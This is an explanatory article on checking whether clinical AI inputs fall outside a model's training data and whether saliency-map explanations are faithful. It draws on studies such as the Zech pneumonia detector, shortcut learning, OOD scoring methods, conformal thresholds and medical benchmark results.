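# Checking whether clinical AI inputs fit the training data and whether explanations reflect the model

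## What are the two checks, and which failures should they catch?

Clinical prediction models estimate, from a patient's scan or record, how likely the patient is to have a disease or come to some harm. Most learn from past cases. A developer collects images or records with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. The patients, equipment, acquisition methods, labels and period behind that collection make up the model's training context. The developer can measure how often the model is right within that context, but the model will usually also return an answer for cases outside it, where nobody has measured its accuracy.

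The first check, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, scores how unusual a case is compared with the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is meant to catch patients, scanners and diseases that the training data lacked. The second, a faithfulness test, examines whether the explanation that often comes with a model's output, typically a heatmap laid over the image, reflects what actually produced that output. It is meant to catch models that reach their answers, often correct ones, from features that have little to do with the disease.

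### One classifier, three hospitals

The pneumonia detector studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how the trouble arises. The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The detector is a convolutional neural network, a layered program that learns visual patterns from labelled images. It takes in one X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns an estimated probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1. It has no access to the patient's history or symptoms.

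To turn a model's probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and every film that scores above it gets a positive call. Zech and colleagues had a screening task in mind and set the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease who get a positive call. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease who also get one. At that sensitivity, the model trained at Mount Sinai had a false-positive rate of 56.8% on new films from Mount Sinai, 82.5% at the NIH and 91.0% in Indiana. These figures are optimistic because the researchers reset the threshold using each hospital's own labelled films, which a hospital that has just bought a product may not have.

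Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Mount Sinai model had an AUROC of 0.802 at its own hospital and 0.717 at the NIH. In Indiana it reached 0.756, which was not a statistically significant drop, but the estimate is imprecise because Indiana contributed only 39 films with pneumonia. So a model can still work at a new hospital. In the more recent *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, the AUROC of a chest X-ray anomaly detector fell by less than two points, from 83.13 to 81.25 on a scale of 100, when its training images came from a different dataset.

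AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted probabilities are useless. Calibration measures how well those probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% probability, about 20 in 100 have the disease. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films but 1.2% of the NIH's, and a model that had learned one site's rate was badly calibrated at the other. On a plot of observed against predicted risk, the ideal slope is 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for a model trained at Mount Sinai and applied at the NIH, to 10.4 for the reverse.

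The person reading the output can't see any of this, because the output is still a probability in the same format. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for OOD detection in medical imaging, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) call such failures silent and note that models are often highly confident on unfamiliar data even when they are entirely wrong. Validation at the home hospital gives no warning either. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out that developers often draw the test films from the same population as the training films.

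The same measures apply to the checks, with a different target. For an OOD detector, sensitivity is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Failure detection means predicting, without the true label, whether a particular output is wrong. Its targets are the wrong outputs, so an alarm on a correct output is false. Readers need to know which of these tasks an AUROC of 0.9 refers to before they can interpret it. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 scans in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

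### What lies outside the training context

Suppose a developer trained the pneumonia model on frontal X-rays of adults from one hospital. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven factors that can make a new image differ from this training data and sorts them into three groups. A contextual shift means the image is the wrong kind of image, a semantic shift introduces a new disease or target, and a covariate shift changes how the image looks or whom it shows but not the disease.

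| Mismatch | Example | Group in Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part or modality | A knee X-ray; a CT slice of the chest | Contextual |
| Poor or different acquisition | A blurred film; a side view | Covariate |
| New scanner or site | Another hospital's image processing | Covariate |
| Excluded population | A child; an adult with an implant | Covariate |
| Unseen disease | A lung condition missing from the labels | Semantic |
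| Changed patient record | A new diagnosis coding scheme; a blood test that the hospital no longer orders | Outside their survey |

The failure in the first row can happen when files are mislabelled or sent to the wrong place. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, a preprint led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, cite evidence that mislabelled CT exams are common. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of chest X-rays sent to a workflow for retinal photographs. A classifier whose only options are "normal" and "pneumonia" will assign one of those labels even to an image of a knee.

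The last row of the table applies to models that read patient records. A changed code or an empty field can be harder to notice than a misplaced knee image, because the record still looks normal. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam (Azizmalayeri, 2026), traces such shifts to differences in patient populations, institutional practice and data collection, and to changes in care over time. Models for intensive care and fall risk made worse predictions for patients outside the training distribution.

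Researchers also distinguish near from far mismatches. Gutbrod and colleagues take a model that separates Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on one type of brain MRI. Scans of the heart or abdomen are far from its training data. In their scheme, scans of brains with stroke lesions are near, as are CT scans of the same patients. The same type of MRI from a scanner withheld from training is closer still, and they class it as a shifted version of the familiar data. Hong and colleagues would put the CT scans in the contextual group, which they think a system should reject without hesitation. Neither scheme is wrong, because where to draw the line is a choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with everyday photographs in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. At one level of added brightness, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, but whether those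 photographs are outside the training distribution is debatable. They argue that only the training images themselves are unambiguously inside it, so anyone who builds a test of OOD detection must decide subjectively where "outside" begins.

A mismatch with the training data can affect a single image or develop across many images over time. If a knee X-ray enters a queue of chest X-rays, the remedy is to stop that image. When a hospital's patients grow older or its scanners change, the images as a whole may shift without any single one standing out. Zamzmi and colleagues therefore use two control charts, one that reacts to individual images and one that adds up small deviations. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, they detected a rise in unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days.

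The data a tool receives can also change overnight. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, its guidance for British hospitals, describes a breast-screening tool whose recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all studies, after a site upgraded its mammography software. Each image presumably still looked like an ordinary mammogram to a radiologist. A new threshold, fitted to the upgraded software, brought the rate back to normal.

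### A child in the adult queue

The same guidance contains a case about a child. The College labels it a hypothetical illustration but also refers to an anonymised clinical example. An emergency department had installed a triage tool that moved abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan. The tool had no regulatory clearance for children, and it did not move the scan up the list. The radiographer saw the abnormality but did not flag it, assuming that the tool would. Adults' and children's scans shared one list, and the radiologist reached the child's scan several hours later.

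The harm came from an omission rather than a misreading, although the College classes the case as misdiagnosis. On a triage list, a scan that the tool has assessed as normal can look just like one it was never fit to assess. Staff who did not know the tool's limits took the absence of an alert to mean that it had assessed the scan. An "outside this tool's range" alarm would have shown them the difference, and it could have relied on the child's age alone, without any statistics. The department chose a blunter remedy and sent every child's head CT to the top of the list, whatever the scan showed.

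Misreadings also happen in practice. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about a tool that missed a brain haemorrhage in a child. It also cites a review in which it was unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children.

### An unusual input and a wrong output

It is tempting to treat "unfamiliar" and "wrong" as the same thing. They come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

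Both right and wrong outputs are common on familiar inputs. The Mount Sinai model is right, for example, when it gives a positive result for an X-ray of an adult Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia. But on X-rays from its own hospital, the model missed 5% of the pneumonia cases and gave a positive result for more than half of the X-rays without pneumonia. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged none of these errors, because the X-rays were not unusual.

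The best medical evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained classifiers on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that contained a ruler or an annotation. They also covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from the same image and ran the model again. In this test, a skin image with a ruler is an unfamiliar input. The output is right if the model classifies the lesion correctly with or without the ruler, and wrong if the model misclassifies it only when the ruler is there, which it sometimes does with as much confidence as on a familiar image.

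The two targets also favour different scores. On the ultrasound images, with one of the two network designs, a score based on distance from the training data separated annotated images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.77, but separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance. The model's highest class probability had AUROCs of 0.56 on the first task and 0.66 on the second. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) already treated the two as related but separate problems.

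Guérin and colleagues conclude that a runtime check, a test applied to each case before anyone acts on the output, should be judged by the wrong outputs it stops. On this view, an alarm on an unfamiliar image that the model handles well is only a nuisance. This is persuasive but incomplete, because Anthony and Kamnitsas also found images that the model diagnosed correctly *only* when the artefact, a ruler, was present. These images count as successes if we only count errors, but a hospital would surely want to know about them, since a ruler in another image may lead the model to the wrong diagnosis.

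### Shortcuts and the explanation check

A model can learn this kind of dependence in training. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) formalizes this with an input *x* containing some part *z* that happens to correlate with the label *y*. Training rewards only low average error, so a model that computes *f(x) = g(z)*, ignoring the rest of the image, does well as long as the correlation holds.

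In the pneumonia data, *z* was the hospital. Radiology staff place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and its appearance differed between sites. A second network, trained only to identify each film's source, was correct for more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Because pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai data as in the NIH data, ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

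Zech and colleagues then tested whether their model would rely on this. They assembled training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the model scored 0.739 on pooled films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With nearly all the cases from Mount Sinai, the shortcut raised the pooled score to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

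Testing at another hospital exposed that failure, but it will not expose every failure. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays labelled as showing one, and a model that looks for the tube could do well in any hospital that treats the condition. It would then miss a new patient who has no tube yet. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, likewise warn that external data alone cannot show that a model relies on pathology. An OOD detector would help little here, because X-rays with chest tubes are well represented in the training data.

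An explanation check is meant to expose this failure. The usual explanation for an image is a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each part of the image for its supposed influence on the output. The map is plausible if it looks right to a human expert, and faithful if it reflects what drove the model. Suppose the pneumonia model relies on the metal token. A map that highlights the lower right lung is plausible but unfaithful, and it will reassure a reader who should be alarmed. A map that highlights the token is far more useful because it is faithful, even though it looks implausible.

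Even a faithful heatmap may not reveal a shortcut. In a sample of 100 NIH films, Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some of the signal that identifies the hospital therefore probably lies over the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, which are properties of the whole picture, in a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. If a heatmap highlights lung tissue, a radiologist cannot tell from it whether the model responded to an infection there or to the sharpness of the image.

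## How can a system recognise an input outside its training context?

An OOD detector compares a score with a threshold. The score can come from the file's description of the patient and scan, the model's output, the model's intermediate values, or a separate model of familiar images. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning a vendor can add them to a finished model without retraining it. Gutbrod and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found that post-hoc methods performed no worse than methods that need extra training.

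### Rules about the file

The simplest detector is a list of conditions. For the adult chest X-ray model, it might raise an alarm unless the image is a frontal chest X-ray and the patient is at least 18. It works without access to the model, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm.

Rules based on metadata fail when the metadata are wrong or incomplete. A rule that accepts only chest films will accept a knee film labelled "chest". Metadata also rarely record what is in the picture. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used skin images with ink annotations, which no metadata field reveals.

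Implants and complications of disease cause the same problem. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outlines the liver on scans. Its outlines were clinically acceptable in 96% of test cases. The two scans it outlined poorly contained a stent and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), neither of which was in its training data.

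### Scores from the model's output

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. If *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The oldest detector for neural networks flags an input when the maximum class probability, maxₖ *p*ₖ, is low. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier already produces. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach but still describe this score as highly competitive with more elaborate ones.

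A confidence threshold can fail to detect inputs outside the training context. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network classified many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. It had learned only the features that distinguish trucks from cars, and a dog's values on those features can fall well within the range for trucks.

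The score also fails on familiar images that are ambiguous. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, fit several labels, and a classifier spreads its probability across them. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores separated these photographs from pictures of classes absent from the model's training data with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A chest film with borderline signs of pneumonia could set off a false alarm in the same way.

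The energy score uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)

Here *T* is a constant, often 1, and inputs with high energy are flagged as unfamiliar. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 7, and another has logits of 2 and −1. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3 in both cases, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.95. With *T* = 1, their energies are −10.05 and −2.05. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, but calculating it requires access to them, which a commercial product may not provide. The score fails when an unfamiliar image produces large logits. Li and colleagues found that this happened with photographs of striped textures, on which the energy score and three other output-based scores did about as well as chance.

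Another option is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree on an input. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as more training data of the same kind are added, even though unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. In a three-class test using a statistical approximation to such an ensemble, more training data made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse.

### Distances between features

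Just before the logits, a network computes a list of numbers, its features, that summarise the image. A detector can compare a new image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this by measuring how far a feature vector *x* lies from the training mean *μ*, relative to how much the training features vary:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

*Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together.

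Suppose there are two features that, in the training data, centre on (0,0), are uncorrelated, and have variances of 4 and 1. The points (3,0) and (0,3) are both 3 units from the centre in ordinary distance. With no correlation, the formula reduces to *D*² = *x*₁²/4 + *x*₂²/1, which gives 2.25 for (3,0) and 9 for (0,3). If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of familiar images have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that cut-off accepts (3,0) and rejects (0,3), because familiar images often lie 3 or more units from the centre along the first feature but very rarely along the second. For a classifier with several classes, the usual version computes a mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one.

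The example also shows that the method fails on an unfamiliar image that differs from the training data only along a high-variance direction. Anthony and colleagues found this with ink on skin images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink resembles the reddish lesions that the classifier had learned to examine and would be expected to be harder to detect. They attribute this to colour differences lying mostly along high-variance directions, so that the formula divides them by a large number. They tested 40 detection methods and found that those using features generally lost more performance than those using the output when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's. Removing the colour-sensitive directions before computing the score reduced the problem for several methods.

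The Gaussian assumption can fail too. If the training scans form two clusters, perhaps because they came from two types of scanner, their overall mean may lie in the empty space between them. A scan that landed there would resemble no familiar scan, but with a single Gaussian it would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance from the new feature vector *z* to the *k*-th closest training vector:

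*r*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The *k*-nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it needs a stored copy of the training features. A single stray knee film in the training data would make other knee films look familiar with *k* = 1, but not with *k* = 50.

Woodland and colleagues compared the two distances on liver-outlining models and report that nearest neighbours did far better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw and averaged features. The Mahalanobis distance struggled partly because a covariance matrix estimated from *n* scans has no inverse if there are *n* or more features, and one of their models had only 337 training scans. Compressing the features first could improve the Mahalanobis score, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

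Distance measures can't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones if the model gives both the same features. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score, which is based on distance between features, separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

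This problem may be worse in medicine, where a model often sees only one kind of image. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation from information theory. If every training image is a chest X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a classifier distinguish diseases. Let *x*_d be the part of the input that identifies its domain, here "X-ray", and let *z* be the learned features. Yang and colleagues prove that if training discards everything the classification task doesn't need, then *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, meaning that the features contain no information about the domain. The proof assumes that the domain features are independent of the features that identify the class, and real networks don't compress their inputs so completely. Still, Yang and colleagues report that when models trained on medical images had to recognise handwritten digits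 as outside their training domain, holding one kind of error to 5% left the other at 53%.

Their remedy first screens out foreign images with a nearest-neighbour test on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on diverse pictures. A second detector then uses the disease classifier's features to look for unfamiliar cases among the remaining images. The general-purpose features are not enough by themselves. They gave an error rate of 0.9% for foreign images, compared with 53% in the earlier digits example, but 79.7% for unfamiliar images from the right domain.

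The performance of a feature-based detector also depends on choices the hospital never sees, including which network layer it uses and how the network was trained. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one artefact was the worst for another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture but were trained differently. Many detectors did well with the standard training recipe and worse with others, and a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection worked. A vendor who retrains a classifier therefore needs to retest its detector, even if the classifier has become more accurate.

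### Models of familiar images

A detector can also work without the classifier by learning what familiar images look like. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image *x* into a short code and then rebuilds it as *x̂*. A network trained only on familiar images is expected to rebuild others badly, so the detector uses the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², to identify unfamiliar images.

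Some unfamiliar images are easy to reconstruct, though. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise from images, often reconstructed photographs of textures accurately without having trained on them. A small abnormality may also add too little to the total error for the system to flag the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel chest film, a new nodule 15 pixels wide covers less than half a percent of the image.

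A normalizing flow estimates a probability density for each image instead. It is a reversible network *f* that turns familiar images into what looks like Gaussian noise. The density of an image then follows from

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det *J*(*x*)|

where *p*_Z is the density of the noise and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*. The second term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. The detector raises an alarm when the density, also called the likelihood, is low. Like an autoencoder, a flow needs only familiar images and no access to the classifier.

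Strange images can still get a higher likelihood than the training images. One reason is that the region where probability density is highest can contain almost none of the total probability. For example, suppose each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image of pure noise has an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every pixel is exactly 0, so a uniformly grey picture has the highest likelihood even though it looks nothing like a typical sample. A typical noise image is at a distance of about 224, the square root of 50,176, from the grey picture, and practically none come near it.

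A detector could flag any image whose distance from the centre is far from 224. Li and colleagues point out that this choice of measurement is arbitrary. If the detector instead used the average pixel value, which is close to 0 for noise images, the grey picture would look typical.

Because of their design, flows trained on real images also rely more on simple relations between neighbouring pixels than on the content of the picture, so they can assign a high likelihood to a smooth image whatever it shows. Anthony and colleagues also cite studies in which the background dominated the result.

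Even a perfect density estimate would not be enough, because it does not show where unfamiliar inputs lie. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement whose familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while unfamiliar values have mean 2 and the same variance. A detector based on the true familiar density gives −2 and 2 the same score and has an AUROC of about 0.86. One that flags high values reaches 0.92. An ideal detector would use the ratio *p*(*x* | outside)/*p*(*x*), but the numerator is unknown.

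Fitting the density model to a classifier's features stops neighbouring pixels from dominating, because the features are far fewer than the pixels and reflect the image's content more than its fine texture. But the density model can't use information the classifier has discarded, and a better fit still doesn't guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to ImageNet features and then deliberately degraded the covariance matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse, while detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) treats this result as independent support for its own analysis of how covariance affects detection.

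### What changes for patient records

A patient record mixes numbers, categories and blanks. The methods above handle numbers most easily, and the covariance matrix is useful for them. Suppose two blood tests usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and both have been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for a patient with values (2,2) and 80 for a patient with values (2,−2). A rule that checked each test separately would treat the two patients alike.

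Mahalanobis distance works poorly for categorical data such as diagnosis codes. Each code usually becomes a variable that is 1 if the patient has the code and 0 otherwise. If one patient in 1,000 has the code, the variance is about 0.001, and having the code adds 999 to the squared distance when the variable is uncorrelated with the others. Any patient with a rare disease would then be flagged, even if the training data included similar patients. A code that never occurred in training can go undetected, because software that has no variable for it may encode the patient as having no diagnosis at all. An explicit rule that flags unknown codes works better for these cases than any distance.

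Developers often fill a missing value with the training average, which can hide an unusual patient. In the earlier example, the point (0,3) becomes (0,0) if its second value is missing, and its squared distance drops from 9 to 0. A patient with every value missing would look completely typical. It is safer to compute the distance from only the recorded values and lower the cut-off to match, from 5.99 for two variables to 3.84 for one. Developers can also add a variable that records whether each test was done, since doctors tend to order some tests only when they are worried. This would help reveal when a hospital has stopped ordering a routine test.

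Gower's distance is a standard choice for finding nearest neighbours in data that mix numerical and categorical variables. It scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, leaving out variables with missing values. The average can hide a single important mismatch. With 50 recorded variables, the largest possible difference on one of them adds only 0.02 to the distance.

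Which checks work also depends on the type of model. Many models for patient records consist of decision trees, which have no layer of learned features in which to measure distance. Their output may also stay the same when a value is impossible. If the highest split on age is at 80, the model gives the same prediction, with the same confidence, whether a patient's age is entered as 81 or mistakenly as 810. A rule that limits age to a plausible range would catch this error.

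### From a score to an alarm

A cut-off like 5.99 is correct only if the features are Gaussian. Developers can avoid that assumption by scoring familiar cases held out from training and setting the cut-off at the value that 95% of the scores fall below. About 5% of new familiar cases should then trigger a false alarm. Training cases are a poor substitute because the model has adapted to them, so they tend to look more typical than new ones. Yang and colleagues did set their first filter's threshold using training images, at the value that 99% of the training images scored below. This is probably less harmful there because the filter's features come from a network that was not trained on those images.

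A conformal p-value turns the same idea into an exact statement. It compares a new case's score with the scores of *n* held-out familiar cases, the calibration set:

*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new case's score, *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A detector that raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.05 or less would flag this case. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new case itself. As a result, *p* can never fall below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration cases, so a hospital that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them.

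The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. If this holds, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and its probability of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This is true for any of the scores above, however poor, and for any data distribution.

Exchangeability fails if the calibration cases are out of date or come from a different mix of patients. It can also fail when one patient contributes many scans. One test set used by Woodland and colleagues contained 352 scans from 71 patients, and a calibration set like that would hold much less information than its size suggests. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with 99 calibration cases and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate at a given hospital would typically differ from the target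 by about two percentage points. The rate could be much higher for a subgroup, such as very old patients.

The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar inputs. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it but catch only 5% of the unfamiliar images. A value of *p* = 0.03 means that about 3% of familiar cases would look at least as extreme as this input, not that the input has a 97% chance of being unfamiliar.

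### Why no detector works against everything

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate must accept a region of possible inputs that contains 95% of familiar cases. If a new disease produces films that all fall within this region, the detector will never flag them. Moving the region only changes which new inputs the detector misses.

Fang, Li and colleagues formalised this difficulty in a series of theorems in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar cases, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its family of detectors can achieve, for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. They prove that this is impossible for any family that offers a real choice of detectors if all combinations are permitted.

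The trouble comes from overlap. If a share α of incoming cases is unfamiliar, the overall error is

*R* = (1 − α) *R*_in + α *R*_out

where *R*_in is the error on familiar cases and *R*_out the error on unfamiliar ones. When the same input could be either, the best decision about it depends on α and on how common that input is among unfamiliar cases. Familiar training data reveal neither.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the family of detectors has limited flexibility. The follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that in one such setting, detection is learnable only if the family contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Fang and colleagues also find cases in which detection is learnable, including images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both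 content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory has been too pessimistic. They relax the definition by allowing algorithms that eventually succeed even though nobody can state in advance how many cases they will need. The answer then depends on what one is willing to assume:

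| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not with two or more variables |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar data have a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the sample size in advance |

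Under either the gap or the smooth-density assumption, a sample size fixed in advance is enough if the familiar region also has a known maximum width. Under the gap assumption, the procedure accepts a new input if it lies within τ of some training case, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1. This gives some theoretical support to a method already in use, but only if τ is known and the gap is real. A gap between knee and chest images is plausible, but there may be none between healthy lungs and an early lung disease that looks much like them.

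Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can show whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that neither means the input comes from a different distribution. To measure how well the classifier's features could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, they used an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on examples of both. Even with the largest network they tested, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult set of photographs, and detectors without access to the unfamiliar examples did worse.

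Some apparent failures come from the tests, though. *Decodable but Not Detectable* examined a widely used benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911. The paper describes its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and the finding does not remove the underlying limit. That argument is also narrower than its title suggests. It applies to the classifier's features and outputs, not to a rule that rejects a file because the patient is six years old.

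Li and colleagues also doubt that giving the detector examples of outside inputs would get around this limit. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be uncertain about outside examples, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than ten percentage points.

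Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, are more optimistic about hospitals, arguing that many failures there, such as scans of the wrong body part, are predictable. They leave the tumour-outlining model unchanged, which preserves its accuracy, and train a separate classifier on its features to tell lung cancer scans from known outliers. As few as 20 outlier scans were enough for strong results. They report that the detector also generalised to whole categories of outlier withheld from training, but these were all CT scans of the chest or abdomen.

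## How well does this detection work on medical data?

Published AUROCs for OOD detection on medical data range from 0.23 to 1.00. Much of this spread comes from differences in the unfamiliar data researchers chose for testing.

### Scans, cell images and surgical video

Gutbrod and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 24 post-hoc detectors on three classifiers. One classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes in stained tumour tissue, another identifies the instrument in a video frame from gallbladder surgery, and the third is the Alzheimer's model described earlier. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum class probability, nearest neighbours, and ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions along which the training features hardly vary.

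| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ViM | Nearest neighbours | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Other scanners | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Tumour cells | Other tumour types, some from dogs | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Tumour cells | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the picture | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and operations | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
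| Gallbladder surgery | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Brain MRI | Another type of MRI; another scanner | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Brain MRI | Stroke; brain tumours; CT | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Brain MRI | Heart; abdomen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the tumour cell data, as expected, cells from a different medical test are fairly easy to detect, other tumours are hard, and images from a new scanner are hardest, with all three detectors performing close to chance. On brain MRI, the two detectors that use features easily detect every type of unfamiliar input.

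The surgical video results don't follow this pattern. All three detectors did worse on bowel polyps and eye operations than on other abdominal operations, even though the other abdominal operations are more similar to gallbladder surgery. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Part of the reason is that the classifier has a "no instrument" class, and it gave that label to polyp images with more confidence than to familiar frames. Polyp images usually contain no surgical instrument, so the label is arguably correct even though the images are unfamiliar.

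In other cases the classifier's high confidence was not justified. When it labelled a familiar frame "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79%. For frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, the average for the same label was 94%. The features of those frames clustered near the grasper class, and the classifier seems to default to that class for instruments that fit no other.

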